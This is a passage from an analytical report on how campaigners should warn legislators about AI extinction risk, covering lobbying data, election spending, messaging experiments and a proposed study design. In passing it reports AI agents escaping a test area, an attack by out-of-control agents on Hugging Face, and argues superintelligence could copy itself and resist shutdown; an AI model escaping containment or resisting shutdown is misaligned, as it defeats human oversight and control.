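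These numbers are not quite consistent. If 28 meetings were with people outside industry, a ratio of 8.7 to one would mean about 244 were with industry, leaving some 40 of the 314 in neither group. The total is also an undercount, because the government does not publish informal contacts or meetings with ministers' special advisers. The authors' ties to ControlAI matter less here, because anyone can check the official lists.

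A bigger difficulty is that the count does not show what the visitors wanted. A meeting with Google about hospital software or a new data centre counts the same as one about regulating superintelligence. Companies also disagree with each other and change their positions. Hassabis, whose firm was a frequent visitor, publicly supported pacing nine months after the count ended. lgonza accepts that meetings alone do not prove undue influence.

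The figures fit the British results. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, and many of them changed their positions. Companies concentrated on ministers, who have refused a ban and have not yet produced a law. Ministers have other reasons for caution, such as wanting investment and good relations with Trump, so the companies' access does not explain all of it.

### Money in the American elections

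American companies and their owners can also spend money on elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. The first large one devoted to AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in OpenAI. Amodei, who also leads an AI company, gave $1 million to its rival, Public First, which wants tighter regulation.

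The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that $21.3 million of this was spent on the race of one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York state legislature. Bores lost in June, but he said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Legislators elsewhere could conclude from his defeat that regulating AI is politically dangerous, or that it would make them better known.

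The networks became much more timid before the November elections. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to close general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million.

The results were poor for the AI industry, although some of the published numbers exaggerate this. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners. Most of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million and spent $58.6 million on just three of its defeats, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

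Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI money lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the campaign against regulation, but it was a competitor, and Republicans did badly that year with or without help from AI companies.

The money evidently did not scare Congress into silence, since members of both parties called for new rules in September, two months before the elections and with tens of millions of dollars still unspent. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres and AI systems that may take their jobs and "maybe kill us all". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also reports that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres well before extinction became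 a mainstream subject. Some of the legislators who demanded action that month may have been responding to voters' anger, which neither ControlAI nor Coxon had created.

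## What do experiments and surveys show about blunt and softer messages?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which some legislators hear about extinction, others hear about nearer harms, and both groups get the same request. The 48.5 per cent signing rate in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* has no comparison group, because ControlAI gave everyone the blunt version. Researchers have tested softer messages on legislators and the extinction message on the public. Their results suggest that warning of extinction is a poor way to mobilise voters. It is unclear whether the warning also does worse in a private meeting with a legislator, and finding out would take a fairly large experiment.

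### Six emails to 7,300 legislators

The most relevant study took place in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six randomly assigned emails with an invitation to a webinar on AI.

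The emails combined three types of content with two framings. Some legislators got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. One framing stressed economic and technological competition, such as the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The other stressed ethics and social effects, such as the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

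Schiff and Schiff counted who clicked on the links and who registered for the webinar or attended it. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 100 out of every 1,000 legislators had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Schiff and Schiff treat those two results as equal. The two framings also did equally well, whatever the legislator's party.

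On this evidence, giving legislators something substantial to read matters more than how a campaigner frames it. But the experiment tested only softer framings, wrongful arrests and competition with China, so it cannot show how legislators would have reacted to an email about extinction.

Engagement is also different from support. An aide may have clicked instead of the legislator, and a legislator who reads a story about China may decide that America should build AI faster. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can even undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. An extinction email might get more clicks than any of the six because it is alarming, yet win fewer votes for a bill.

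Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were more likely to engage. This fits García Martínez's experience with British parliamentarians who had no known interest in AI.

### What moves the public

The strongest evidence against the blunt message comes from an October 2025 survey of the American public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe the extinction risk is real and hope public pressure over everyday harms will produce laws that also protect against catastrophe.

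One survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance.

Messages about jobs ranked as the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Changing a message's style made less difference than changing its theme.

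The scores are relative, so they show which message people preferred but not how many people each message would persuade to act. If the jobs message would get 30 people in 1,000 to write to their representative, the ranking would be the same whether the extinction message would get 25 or one.

Three sentences are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. One unpopular sentence can lower a whole theme's average. Without the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", the average for mental health rose to zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

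Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor result. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These reasons are plausible, but they acknowledge that the evidence for them comes from research on other subjects. The third reason may apply less since July 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face gave people a real example of AI agents out of control. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's warning showed that an extinction message can get attention. Nobody has repeated the test since then to see whether such a message can also get people to act.

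The weapons theme, the closest in the survey to misuse, did better than existential risk. It did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, who might be hard to reach with other warnings about AI.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested a different set of messages on almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. They showed people unattributed quotations from public figures. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Only 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. None of the quotations was about extinction, so the results confirm that criticism of AI can be popular without mentioning it.

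### Why a legislator in a meeting may react differently

An online survey respondent reads one sentence about extinction, cannot ask how extinction would happen, and judges the sentence against three others within seconds. García Martínez, by contrast, opens with the signatories of the 2023 statement and has most of an hour to answer objections. A claim that sounds absurd in one sentence may seem reasonable after a longer discussion, or questions may expose its weaknesses.

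Legislators can also do more about the risk than voters can. A voter who comes to believe that AI may kill everyone might feel helpless and prefer to think about something else, but an MP can question a minister the following week. An MP can also act on more than one danger, for example by signing one statement about superintelligence and another about chatbots and children.

Some differences between survey respondents and legislators work against the blunt message. A respondent risks nothing by calling a message compelling, but a legislator who repeats it may look foolish. Legislators also have to consider how their constituents will react. If voters care more about jobs, an MP who leaves a briefing privately worried about extinction may still give a speech about jobs. Most speakers in the British debates did choose subjects other than extinction.

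The results from the public therefore matter most for the emails that ControlAI asks constituents to send. Constituents need a reason to write, and for most people that reason is probably their work or their children. The results are a much poorer guide to what ControlAI's own staff should tell legislators.

### An hour at Harvard

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 was more like a briefing. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

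Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, but the average rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, because 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. Another 29 went up and six went down.

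The talk had the most effect on people who were new to the subject. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Most of the legislators García Martínez meets are more like the newcomers, while a congressional aide who covers AI full time may be more like the experts. These groups are very small, though, and two experts lowering their estimates is not enough to show a trend.

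The audience was also unusually receptive. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are likely to be worried already, and 93 per cent of this audience agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The Harvard audience's initial estimate of the probability was ten times the 5 per cent median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in a 2023 survey. Another 40 people answered only the survey before the talk. If some of them left early because the talk annoyed them, the published result is too favourable.

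Both authors were on stage, and one was promoting a book. The survey was anonymous, but people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may still want to give the answer the speaker hopes for. No comparison audience heard a talk on misuse or jobs, so a softer talk might have moved people just as much.

The result is still some evidence against the claim that blunt talk of extinction makes people defensive. Only six of the 89 became less worried, even though Kestin had put the other side's arguments to Soares. However, the study did not ask anyone to sign a statement, and a person can raise an estimate from 50 to 70 per cent without acting on it.

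### The messenger may matter more than the message

Political scientists have tested lobbying on real legislators, though not about AI. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments from 2016 to 2018. In the first, two people briefed members of a south-eastern state legislature on bills to help veterans. One was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who now campaigned for veterans. The other worked for the legislature's caucus on veterans' issues.

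Both gave the same information face to face, and each covered randomly assigned legislators and bills. The staffer's briefings raised the share of legislators who cosponsored a bill by about four percentage points. The campaigner met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but his briefings had no detectable effect. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information by email, or by email and post, and asked for supportive tweets. These messages had no effect either, and in the last experiment no legislator tweeted.

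Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators respond to information but are wary when it comes from a lobbyist. ControlAI's staff are outsiders with something to ask for, so they are more like the campaigner than the staffer. García Martínez's habit of opening with other people's names therefore seems sensible, since Hinton and Bengio are harder to dismiss as lobbyists. Her advice to accept coffee also has some support from an experiment Camp and colleagues cite, in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking the legislators' staff to dinner, but not by lobbying the staff in the capitol building.

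A group of 24 legislators is too small to support firm conclusions. The bills were also on a familiar subject, and a briefing can probably change opinions more when legislators know nothing about the topic. But the experiments show why comparing ControlAI's results with those of a group that uses a softer message wouldn't teach us much. A difference might come from the staff, their reputation or their contacts rather than the message. A fair test would need the same people to deliver both messages.

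### What officials thought already

Surveys can show which dangers officials already worry about, and so how much a campaigner has to explain, though the oldest are now mostly of historical interest. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and again in 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. This is one of the largest changes of opinion in any of these studies, and the most likely cause was the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. The harms that officials most often expected from AI were surveillance and misinformation.

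In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which the pollster YouGov carried out at about the same time, 44 per cent of British MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. So García Martínez's impression that most parliamentarians knew little about AI was probably right, and not just a result of who agreed to meet her.

Democratic and Republican state legislators agreed more about AI's risks than about how to address them. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. Sixty-five per cent thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About three quarters of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major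 concern. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited took part, so the sample probably leans towards those interested in AI.

Jacobson and colleagues also followed several bills through state legislatures. One was a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its sponsor first argued that the software could be racially biased. When some other legislators objected, he instead emphasised that nobody could see how the software reached its conclusions. The Republican-dominated legislature passed an amended version unanimously. Jacobson and colleagues infer that parties cooperate more easily on a new problem than on one that reminds them of an old dispute.

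That finding has mixed implications for the blunt message about extinction. Neither party is identified with the issue of superintelligence, whereas a warning about jobs or discrimination may sound to some Republicans like a Democratic cause. But the blunt message usually comes with a request for a ban, which is one of the most formal kinds of regulation, so a Republican might accept the danger more easily than the remedy.

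Surveys of people who work in Congress have not covered which danger from AI would persuade them to act. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), for example, reports that 57 per cent of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI.

The most useful recent survey, in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 national security officials and experts. It ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, ending the day before Hugging Face disclosed its breach. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had served in the US government, and about one in six of those had been in Congress as a member, on the staff or in a support agency.

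Misuse was their greatest worry. When asked for the three biggest threats from AI to national security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Only 39 per cent included humans gradually ceding agency to AI. A campaigner who leads with misuse would be telling most of these people something they already believe.

But they did not dismiss loss of control. Their median estimate was a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and a quarter of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050. The question about control is rather vague. OpenAI's agents got out of their test area while the survey was open, so someone with a loose definition could say that AI had already escaped control. This vagueness may partly explain why the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to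 75 per cent.

The sample leans towards people concerned about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, recruited respondents through its professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute supported the work. Even so, many of the security officials surveyed appear ready to hear about loss of control, although they rank misuse higher. This casts doubt on the idea that security officials will listen only to warnings about terrorists and hostile states.

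### The missing experiment

A group could settle most of this question with an experiment. It would email legislators the same invitation to a briefing on the risks of advanced AI, then randomly assign those who accepted to a blunt or a softer version. The blunt briefing would explain how superintelligence could escape control and kill everyone. The softer one would explain how terrorists or criminals could use AI to make weapons or attack hospitals. Both would last 45 minutes and end with a request to sign the same statement.

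Suppose that 50 per cent of legislators sign after one briefing and 35 per cent after the other. With 50 people in each group, about 25 would sign in the first and 17 or 18 in the second. Luck could easily produce a gap of that size, just as 50 tosses of a coin can give 18 heads one day and 25 the next. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

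Here p₁ and p₂ are the two signing rates. The number 7.84 reflects two common standards, a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 50 and 35 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or about 166. The experiment therefore needs about 170 legislators in each group, or 340 altogether, and far more to detect a smaller difference.

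| Share who sign after one briefing | Share who sign after the other | Legislators in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | about 90 | about 180 |
| 50% | 35% | about 170 | about 340 |
| 50% | 40% | about 385 | about 770 |
| 50% | 45% | about 1,560 | about 3,120 |

ControlAI has briefed a little over 300 legislators in four countries since 2024, so even the second row would require about as many new meetings as its whole campaign so far. The fourth row would require more legislators than the UK Parliament and the three devolved legislatures have combined. American state legislatures, which have about 7,300 members, are the obvious place to find more. They can pass their own AI laws, and most of their members have probably never had a briefing on superintelligence.

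Camp and colleagues needed fewer people because they compared several bills for each legislator. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* includes Zelizer's account of an earlier experiment with the same design, in which he briefed about 75 legislators on four bills each, picked at random from 16. He could then compare each legislator's support for those four bills with their support for the other 12. This design doesn't work for comparing blunt and softer briefings on AI, because a legislator who has heard that AI may kill everyone cannot then hear the softer briefing without being influenced by the first.

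A statement that calls for independent tests of the most powerful AI systems before release, without naming a particular danger, would suit both groups. If the statement mentioned extinction, the softer group would hear the blunt message at the end of the meeting, and if it mentioned only terrorists, the blunt group would wonder why.

ControlAI's staff believe in the blunt message and have practised it for two years, so they might give the softer briefing half-heartedly. It would be better to use briefers who have no stake in the result and are trained equally in both versions. If legislators agreed, the briefers could record the meetings so that someone else could check they had followed the script. The organisers should also keep the signatures private until the last meeting, because names from one group could sway legislators in the other. Some legislators would still discuss the briefings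 with each other, which would make the difference in effect look smaller than it is.

This design leaves out people who refuse the invitation, and a blunt invitation might put many of them off. To test that, the organisers would have to vary the email as well and count everyone they wrote to. If one in five legislators accepted whichever invitation they received, signing rates of 50 and 35 per cent among those who came would be 10 and 7 per cent of everyone invited. The experiment would then need about 1,350 legislators in each group. An easier first step would be to repeat Schiff and Schiff's study with one blunt email and one about misuse, and to count how many legislators agree to a meeting. If 6 per cent accepted one and 4 per cent the other, the study would need about 1,860 legislators in each group, which together make up roughly half of all state legislators.

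Signatures should not be the only measure, because the blunt briefing might win fewer of them than the softer one but produce supporters who are readier to back a ban. Six months later, the researchers could check which legislators had sponsored a bill, given a speech or asked for a hearing, and whether the measures they supported would restrict the development of superintelligence or only its misuse.

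## Should campaigners speak of extinction or lead with nearer dangers?

Campaigners have no experiment to guide them, so they choose a message based on principle, experience and guesses about politicians. The right choice depends largely on what they want legislators to do. A group that wants a ban on superintelligence has to explain at some point why superintelligence might kill everyone, because the nearer dangers have less drastic remedies. But campaigners for independent tests of new models can lead with cyberattacks or weapons and lose little.

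### The case for bluntness

Gabriel Alfour's main argument is moral. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, published in February 2026, he urges AI policy groups to make sure their staff mention extinction when they talk to politicians. In a reply to a critic, he adds that many people think it is dishonest for someone who works on AI policy and believes in the extinction risk not to make that belief abundantly clear. García Martínez puts the same rule more practically: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." If a campaigner tells a Labour peer that AI threatens jobs and a Conservative that it threatens Britain's lead over China, the two may compare what they were told.

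But campaigners can honestly open with a secondary worry as long as they don't hide their main one. Someone who fears both engineered pandemics and AI takeover can spend half an hour on pandemics without saying anything false. This becomes deceptive when the listener would feel tricked on learning what the campaigner really wanted. About ten civil-society groups came close to this in a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for "red lines" that AI must not cross, yet their text named no specific danger, not even cyberattacks, because they hoped a vague document would gain them access. A French think tank hesitated for two weeks and then refused to co-sign.

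Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, thinks bluntness also works better. He argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners pick up on a speaker's manner. They will treat the belief that AI will kill us all as shameful if campaigners seem ashamed of it, and they are more likely to take the threat seriously if campaigners treat it as obvious and serious. Soares suspects that many advocates mistake their own discomfort for evidence about how others will react. The staffers who told García Martínez that nobody would sign a text with the word "extinction" in it may have made that mistake. But legislators meet confident lobbyists every day, and García Martínez warns that confidence is easy to come by in Parliament and often suspect.

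Another argument for speaking of extinction is that legislators tend to support only measures that address the dangers they fear. A legislator who fears only terrorists will vote to restrict access to the most capable models, and perhaps to require companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders, but she has no reason to stop a vetted laboratory from building a far more powerful model.

The head of the French think tank, who briefs officials in Europe and at international bodies, saw ministers' advisers become more interested in cyberattacks after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but their concern did not extend to extinction. He also thinks a policy is fragile if officials adopt it without understanding the reason, because none of them can defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

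However, people can support the same law for different reasons. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act talk about public safety and infrastructure, but their bill could let officials stop fully automated AI research. A campaign may need only a few legislators who fear extinction, as long as they help write the bill and the others don't bargain away its most important clause. This is easier with a testing law than with a permanent ban, which would cost companies more each year as the technology improved.

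A final argument for speaking of extinction is that someone has to do it first. Alfour recalls experts warning ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction, and points to the 112 British legislators who had signed by February. He blames the long silence on what he calls "the Spectre", a habit in the AI safety community of finding clever reasons to do anything other than tell people about the risk. Each reason is defensible, but together, he argues, they delayed the warning by ten years. There is such silence in some places. For example, of the 1,534 written submissions that organisations sent to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, only about ten explicitly discussed extinction or a permanent loss of human power, though a recount found 108 that raised loss of control in some form.

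One of Alfour's readers was unimpressed by the signatures. By this reader's count, only 35 of the 112 signatories were MPs. The reader searched the web for five of them and found only one, Ben Lake, speaking about superintelligence. The searches for the other four turned up either nothing or remarks on deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. The reader also found a parliamentary motion that 33 MPs had signed that month, and concluded that plenty of MPs simply dislike AI. The point is fair, though five MPs is a tiny sample.

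Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. The reader thought information might be enough for the first kind, but that the second requires legislators to accept the campaigners' view of the world. Alfour calls persuasion "literally the easiest step" because everybody wants to stay alive, but a legislator also has to believe the danger is real and put it ahead of hospitals and housing.

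Alfour answered that he wants a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. The September letter supporting Sobel's ban was one of these actions, though an easier one because ministers were sure to block the bill.

### The case for starting with nearer dangers

The simplest objection to talking about extinction is that it seems far away. Brookings repeated a quip, attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It also cited a survey from early 2025 in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. AI progress has since made both points outdated.

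Even a near danger can feel unreal. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people shut out reminders of death, but that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, nevertheless affected public opinion and policy because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities. If they are right, extinction from AI will be hard to convey until people have seen something comparable. The attack on Hugging Face is a poor substitute because it hurt nobody.

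A legislator may also feel powerless. Alfour accepts that most representatives can do little alone, and wants campaigners to find a suitable action for each of them. This works when the action is a speech or a question to a minister, but no backbencher can deliver a treaty.

Extreme claims can also damage campaigners' credibility. Some American groups that work mainly on catastrophic risks present themselves as ordinary think tanks for this reason. The head of a small Washington lobbying group argues that this is a mistake, because politicians who believe them have no reason to call them in an AI emergency, and politicians who don't will know that the group misrepresented itself. This is a good argument against hiding a group's main purpose, but it does not apply to a think tank that really does work on many subjects.

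The French think tank's head acknowledges that groups known purely for campaigning can get only so far with international institutions. One of his solutions is for respected organisations to invite blunt scientists to speak at their events, so that the organisations keep their access and officials still hear the warning.

Exaggeration probably does more damage than the word "extinction". On its home page, ControlAI repeats the inflated comparison with nuclear war from its Canadian statement. Giving dates is also risky. If legislators hear that superintelligence may arrive before 2030 and it does not, they will remember the prediction, and the word "may" will do little to protect the campaigners' credibility.

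Others want to talk about nearer harms because those harms matter in themselves. The technology critic Paris Marx argues in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026) that generative AI is hurting people today and that there is no need to fantasise about science fiction. Nearer harms also get the public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

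Blunt campaigners can agree that these harms are urgent and still say that somebody has to work on extinction. Some would use nearer harms to explain the bigger one. A LessWrong reader suggests answering complaints about racist AI by saying that the companies could not fix it if they tried, because they cannot control how their systems behave. "Could not" is too strong, since training can reduce bias, but the approach suits any harm that developers did not intend, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to kill himself. It does not suit unemployment, because an employer who replaces staff with AI has a system that does what the employer wants. Jobs was the most persuasive theme in the American survey, but it may also be the least useful for explaining loss of control.

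Misuse and security also fit the way governments already work. Parliaments have committees on defence, health and policing, and criminal law already covers hacking and weapons. A minister can extend an existing duty instead of creating a new department. But governments can still be slow to act on familiar problems. Experts have long wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, and the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned the idea, but screening was still not compulsory in the United States in mid-2026.

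Supporters of gradual change hope that small laws will lead to stronger ones. The reader who counted Alfour's MPs thought it unclear whether demanding a moratorium achieved more than seeking extra money for Britain's AI Security Institute and better tests of AI models. Campaigners who speak openly of extinction reply that a small law can satisfy the demand for action without reducing the main danger. The Take It Down Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, but a company could obey it and still build a superintelligence. In September 2026 Miotti urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

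A small law is more useful to these campaigners if a later law can build on it. For example, if inspectors have a legal right to test models, Parliament can later let them forbid a release. Campaigners can also speak of extinction while asking for a small first step, as ControlAI's British campaign did.

### ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes

ControlAI has also led with a nearer danger. Before it began briefing legislators in 2024, it ran short campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes, which are fake images, videos or voices of real people. Alfour says it started with these campaigns partly to get funding. In the deepfake campaign, ControlAI warned that anyone could copy a person with "one photo of you or a 10 second voice clip", and that people used deepfakes for sexual abuse, fraud and harassment.

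Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the campaign misleading in a comment on Alfour's essay. He thought it made deepfakes seem a much bigger problem than they are, with cherry-picked statistics and little argument, though he did not say which statistics he meant. He also suspected bad faith, guessing that ControlAI did not think deepfakes were especially bad and mostly wanted to slow AI down. He believed that if AI posed no extinction risk, regulating it heavily because of deepfakes would do more harm than good.

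Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said the page was for the general public and that the full arguments were in a separate report. He restated the claims more soberly: deepfakes make identity theft and scams much easier, most people find fake pornography of real people abhorrent, and the technology will become ubiquitous because it is so easy to use. He then asked Habryka which parts of the text exaggerated the problem. These are reasonable answers to the first charge, but on the second, Alfour did not directly say whether slowing AI had been one of the aims.

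The campaign could have two motives and still be honest, since people who fear extinction most can also sincerely want to protect victims of fake pornography. If ControlAI would have wanted the same law even if superintelligence were impossible, it could campaign for that law in good conscience. Otherwise, it was using the victims to get something else. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and that uncertainty is a drawback of campaigning on a secondary issue. Once people know a group's main worry, they can doubt its sincerity about everything else, and a legislator who backed the deepfake law may feel used.

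The campaign does not seem to have achieved much. Alfour writes that the results of ControlAI's early work were unclear, and that progress became noticeable only with the Direct Institutional Plan. He treats this as evidence for speaking bluntly, but ControlAI changed its method along with its message, at a time when AI was improving quickly. A campaign against deepfakes that used the same new method might have collected even more names.

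The clearest point of agreement in a bad-tempered exchange was ControlAI's decision to stop campaigning on deepfakes. The reader who doubted Alfour's signatures was glad of it, because they thought campaigns on current issues often turn into dishonest scaremongering.

### Superintelligence as a security threat

Some campaigners try to get the advantages of both messages by presenting superintelligence itself as a threat to national security. Des Browne does this in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, and as a former defence secretary he can speak to security officials as an insider. He recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Today's AI scientists, he argues, report instead that they have no means in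 sight of controlling systems more intelligent than people.

Browne also argues that superintelligence would be worse than a bomb. Unlike a nuclear weapon, it could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, so a state that built one would be giving up control of it. He concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building it, and that Britain should ban it at home and then assemble a coalition for a worldwide ban.

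This version leaves out nothing important. Browne says that superintelligence could extinguish humanity, and his use of "sovereignty" directly raises the problem of control. But the argument depends entirely on whether superintelligence can be controlled. A minister who thinks that whoever builds it first has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it would be tempted to build it before China does, since the alternative might be to live under Chinese dominance. A minister who puts the chance at 10 per cent would see the race as close to suicidal whoever wins. Both would agree that superintelligence is a grave matter of national security.

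Browne's nuclear comparison can mislead in the same way. The United States began its bomb project partly because it feared Germany would build one first, and Britain later built its own. A listener who remembers that history may decide that Britain needs a superintelligence too. Trump drew a similar conclusion at the United Nations.

Campaigners who use the security message need to explain loss of control before they mention rivals or sovereignty. ControlAI's British statement leaves that explanation out, so people who want Britain to win the AI race can sign it.

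### Critics who reject the warning itself

Some critics think campaigners should not talk about extinction, because the warning helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when AI insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that such stories generate press coverage and impress investors.

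The theory that talk of extinction helps sell AI is partly true. A legislator who hears that AI could overpower every government may want to fund it because it is powerful. But someone trying to sell AI would have little reason to ask for a ban on superintelligence. Alfour and Browne both complain that company leaders have become less explicit about extinction since 2023, which would be odd if such talk helped sales. Browne thinks the leaders want to avoid regulation. A warning may also be true even if a company head profits from it.

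The science writer Philip Ball makes a better criticism in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He complains that journalists barely questioned Jacob Coxon and his former colleagues because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." The criticism also applies to ControlAI, because García Martínez opens her briefings with a list of famous signatories. Those names are a good reason to listen to the rest of the briefing, but they cannot replace an explanation of how AI might escape control.

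Jones (2026) asks for that explanation in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for Pull The Plug, a British grassroots movement against the harms of AI. He says there is no evidence for the extinction claim or for recursive self-improvement. His claim about recursive self-improvement was already out of date, because companies were using AI to help build their next models, although nobody had shown that this would end in extinction. Pull The Plug's position also means that campaigners who speak bluntly of extinction cannot count on the support of everyone who wants to restrain AI companies.

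Uncertainty alone is a weak reason for legislators to ignore the risk. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* lists premises behind the warning, including that superintelligence would be almost all-powerful, that it would be unfriendly by default, that current methods can produce it, and that chatbots are a major step towards it. If each of these four had only an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 6 per cent. No government would approve an aircraft with a 6 per cent chance of crashing. The even odds are invented, and someone who thinks one premise nearly impossible will get a far smaller number.

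The same essay calls the doomers' political strategy "hopelessly confused" even if all their premises are right. Fear of dangerous AI was one reason people founded OpenAI, which gives some support to the worry that warnings can backfire. Campaigners can reply that those early warnings came without a clear request, whereas ControlAI asks for a specific law.

### More advocates or more researchers?

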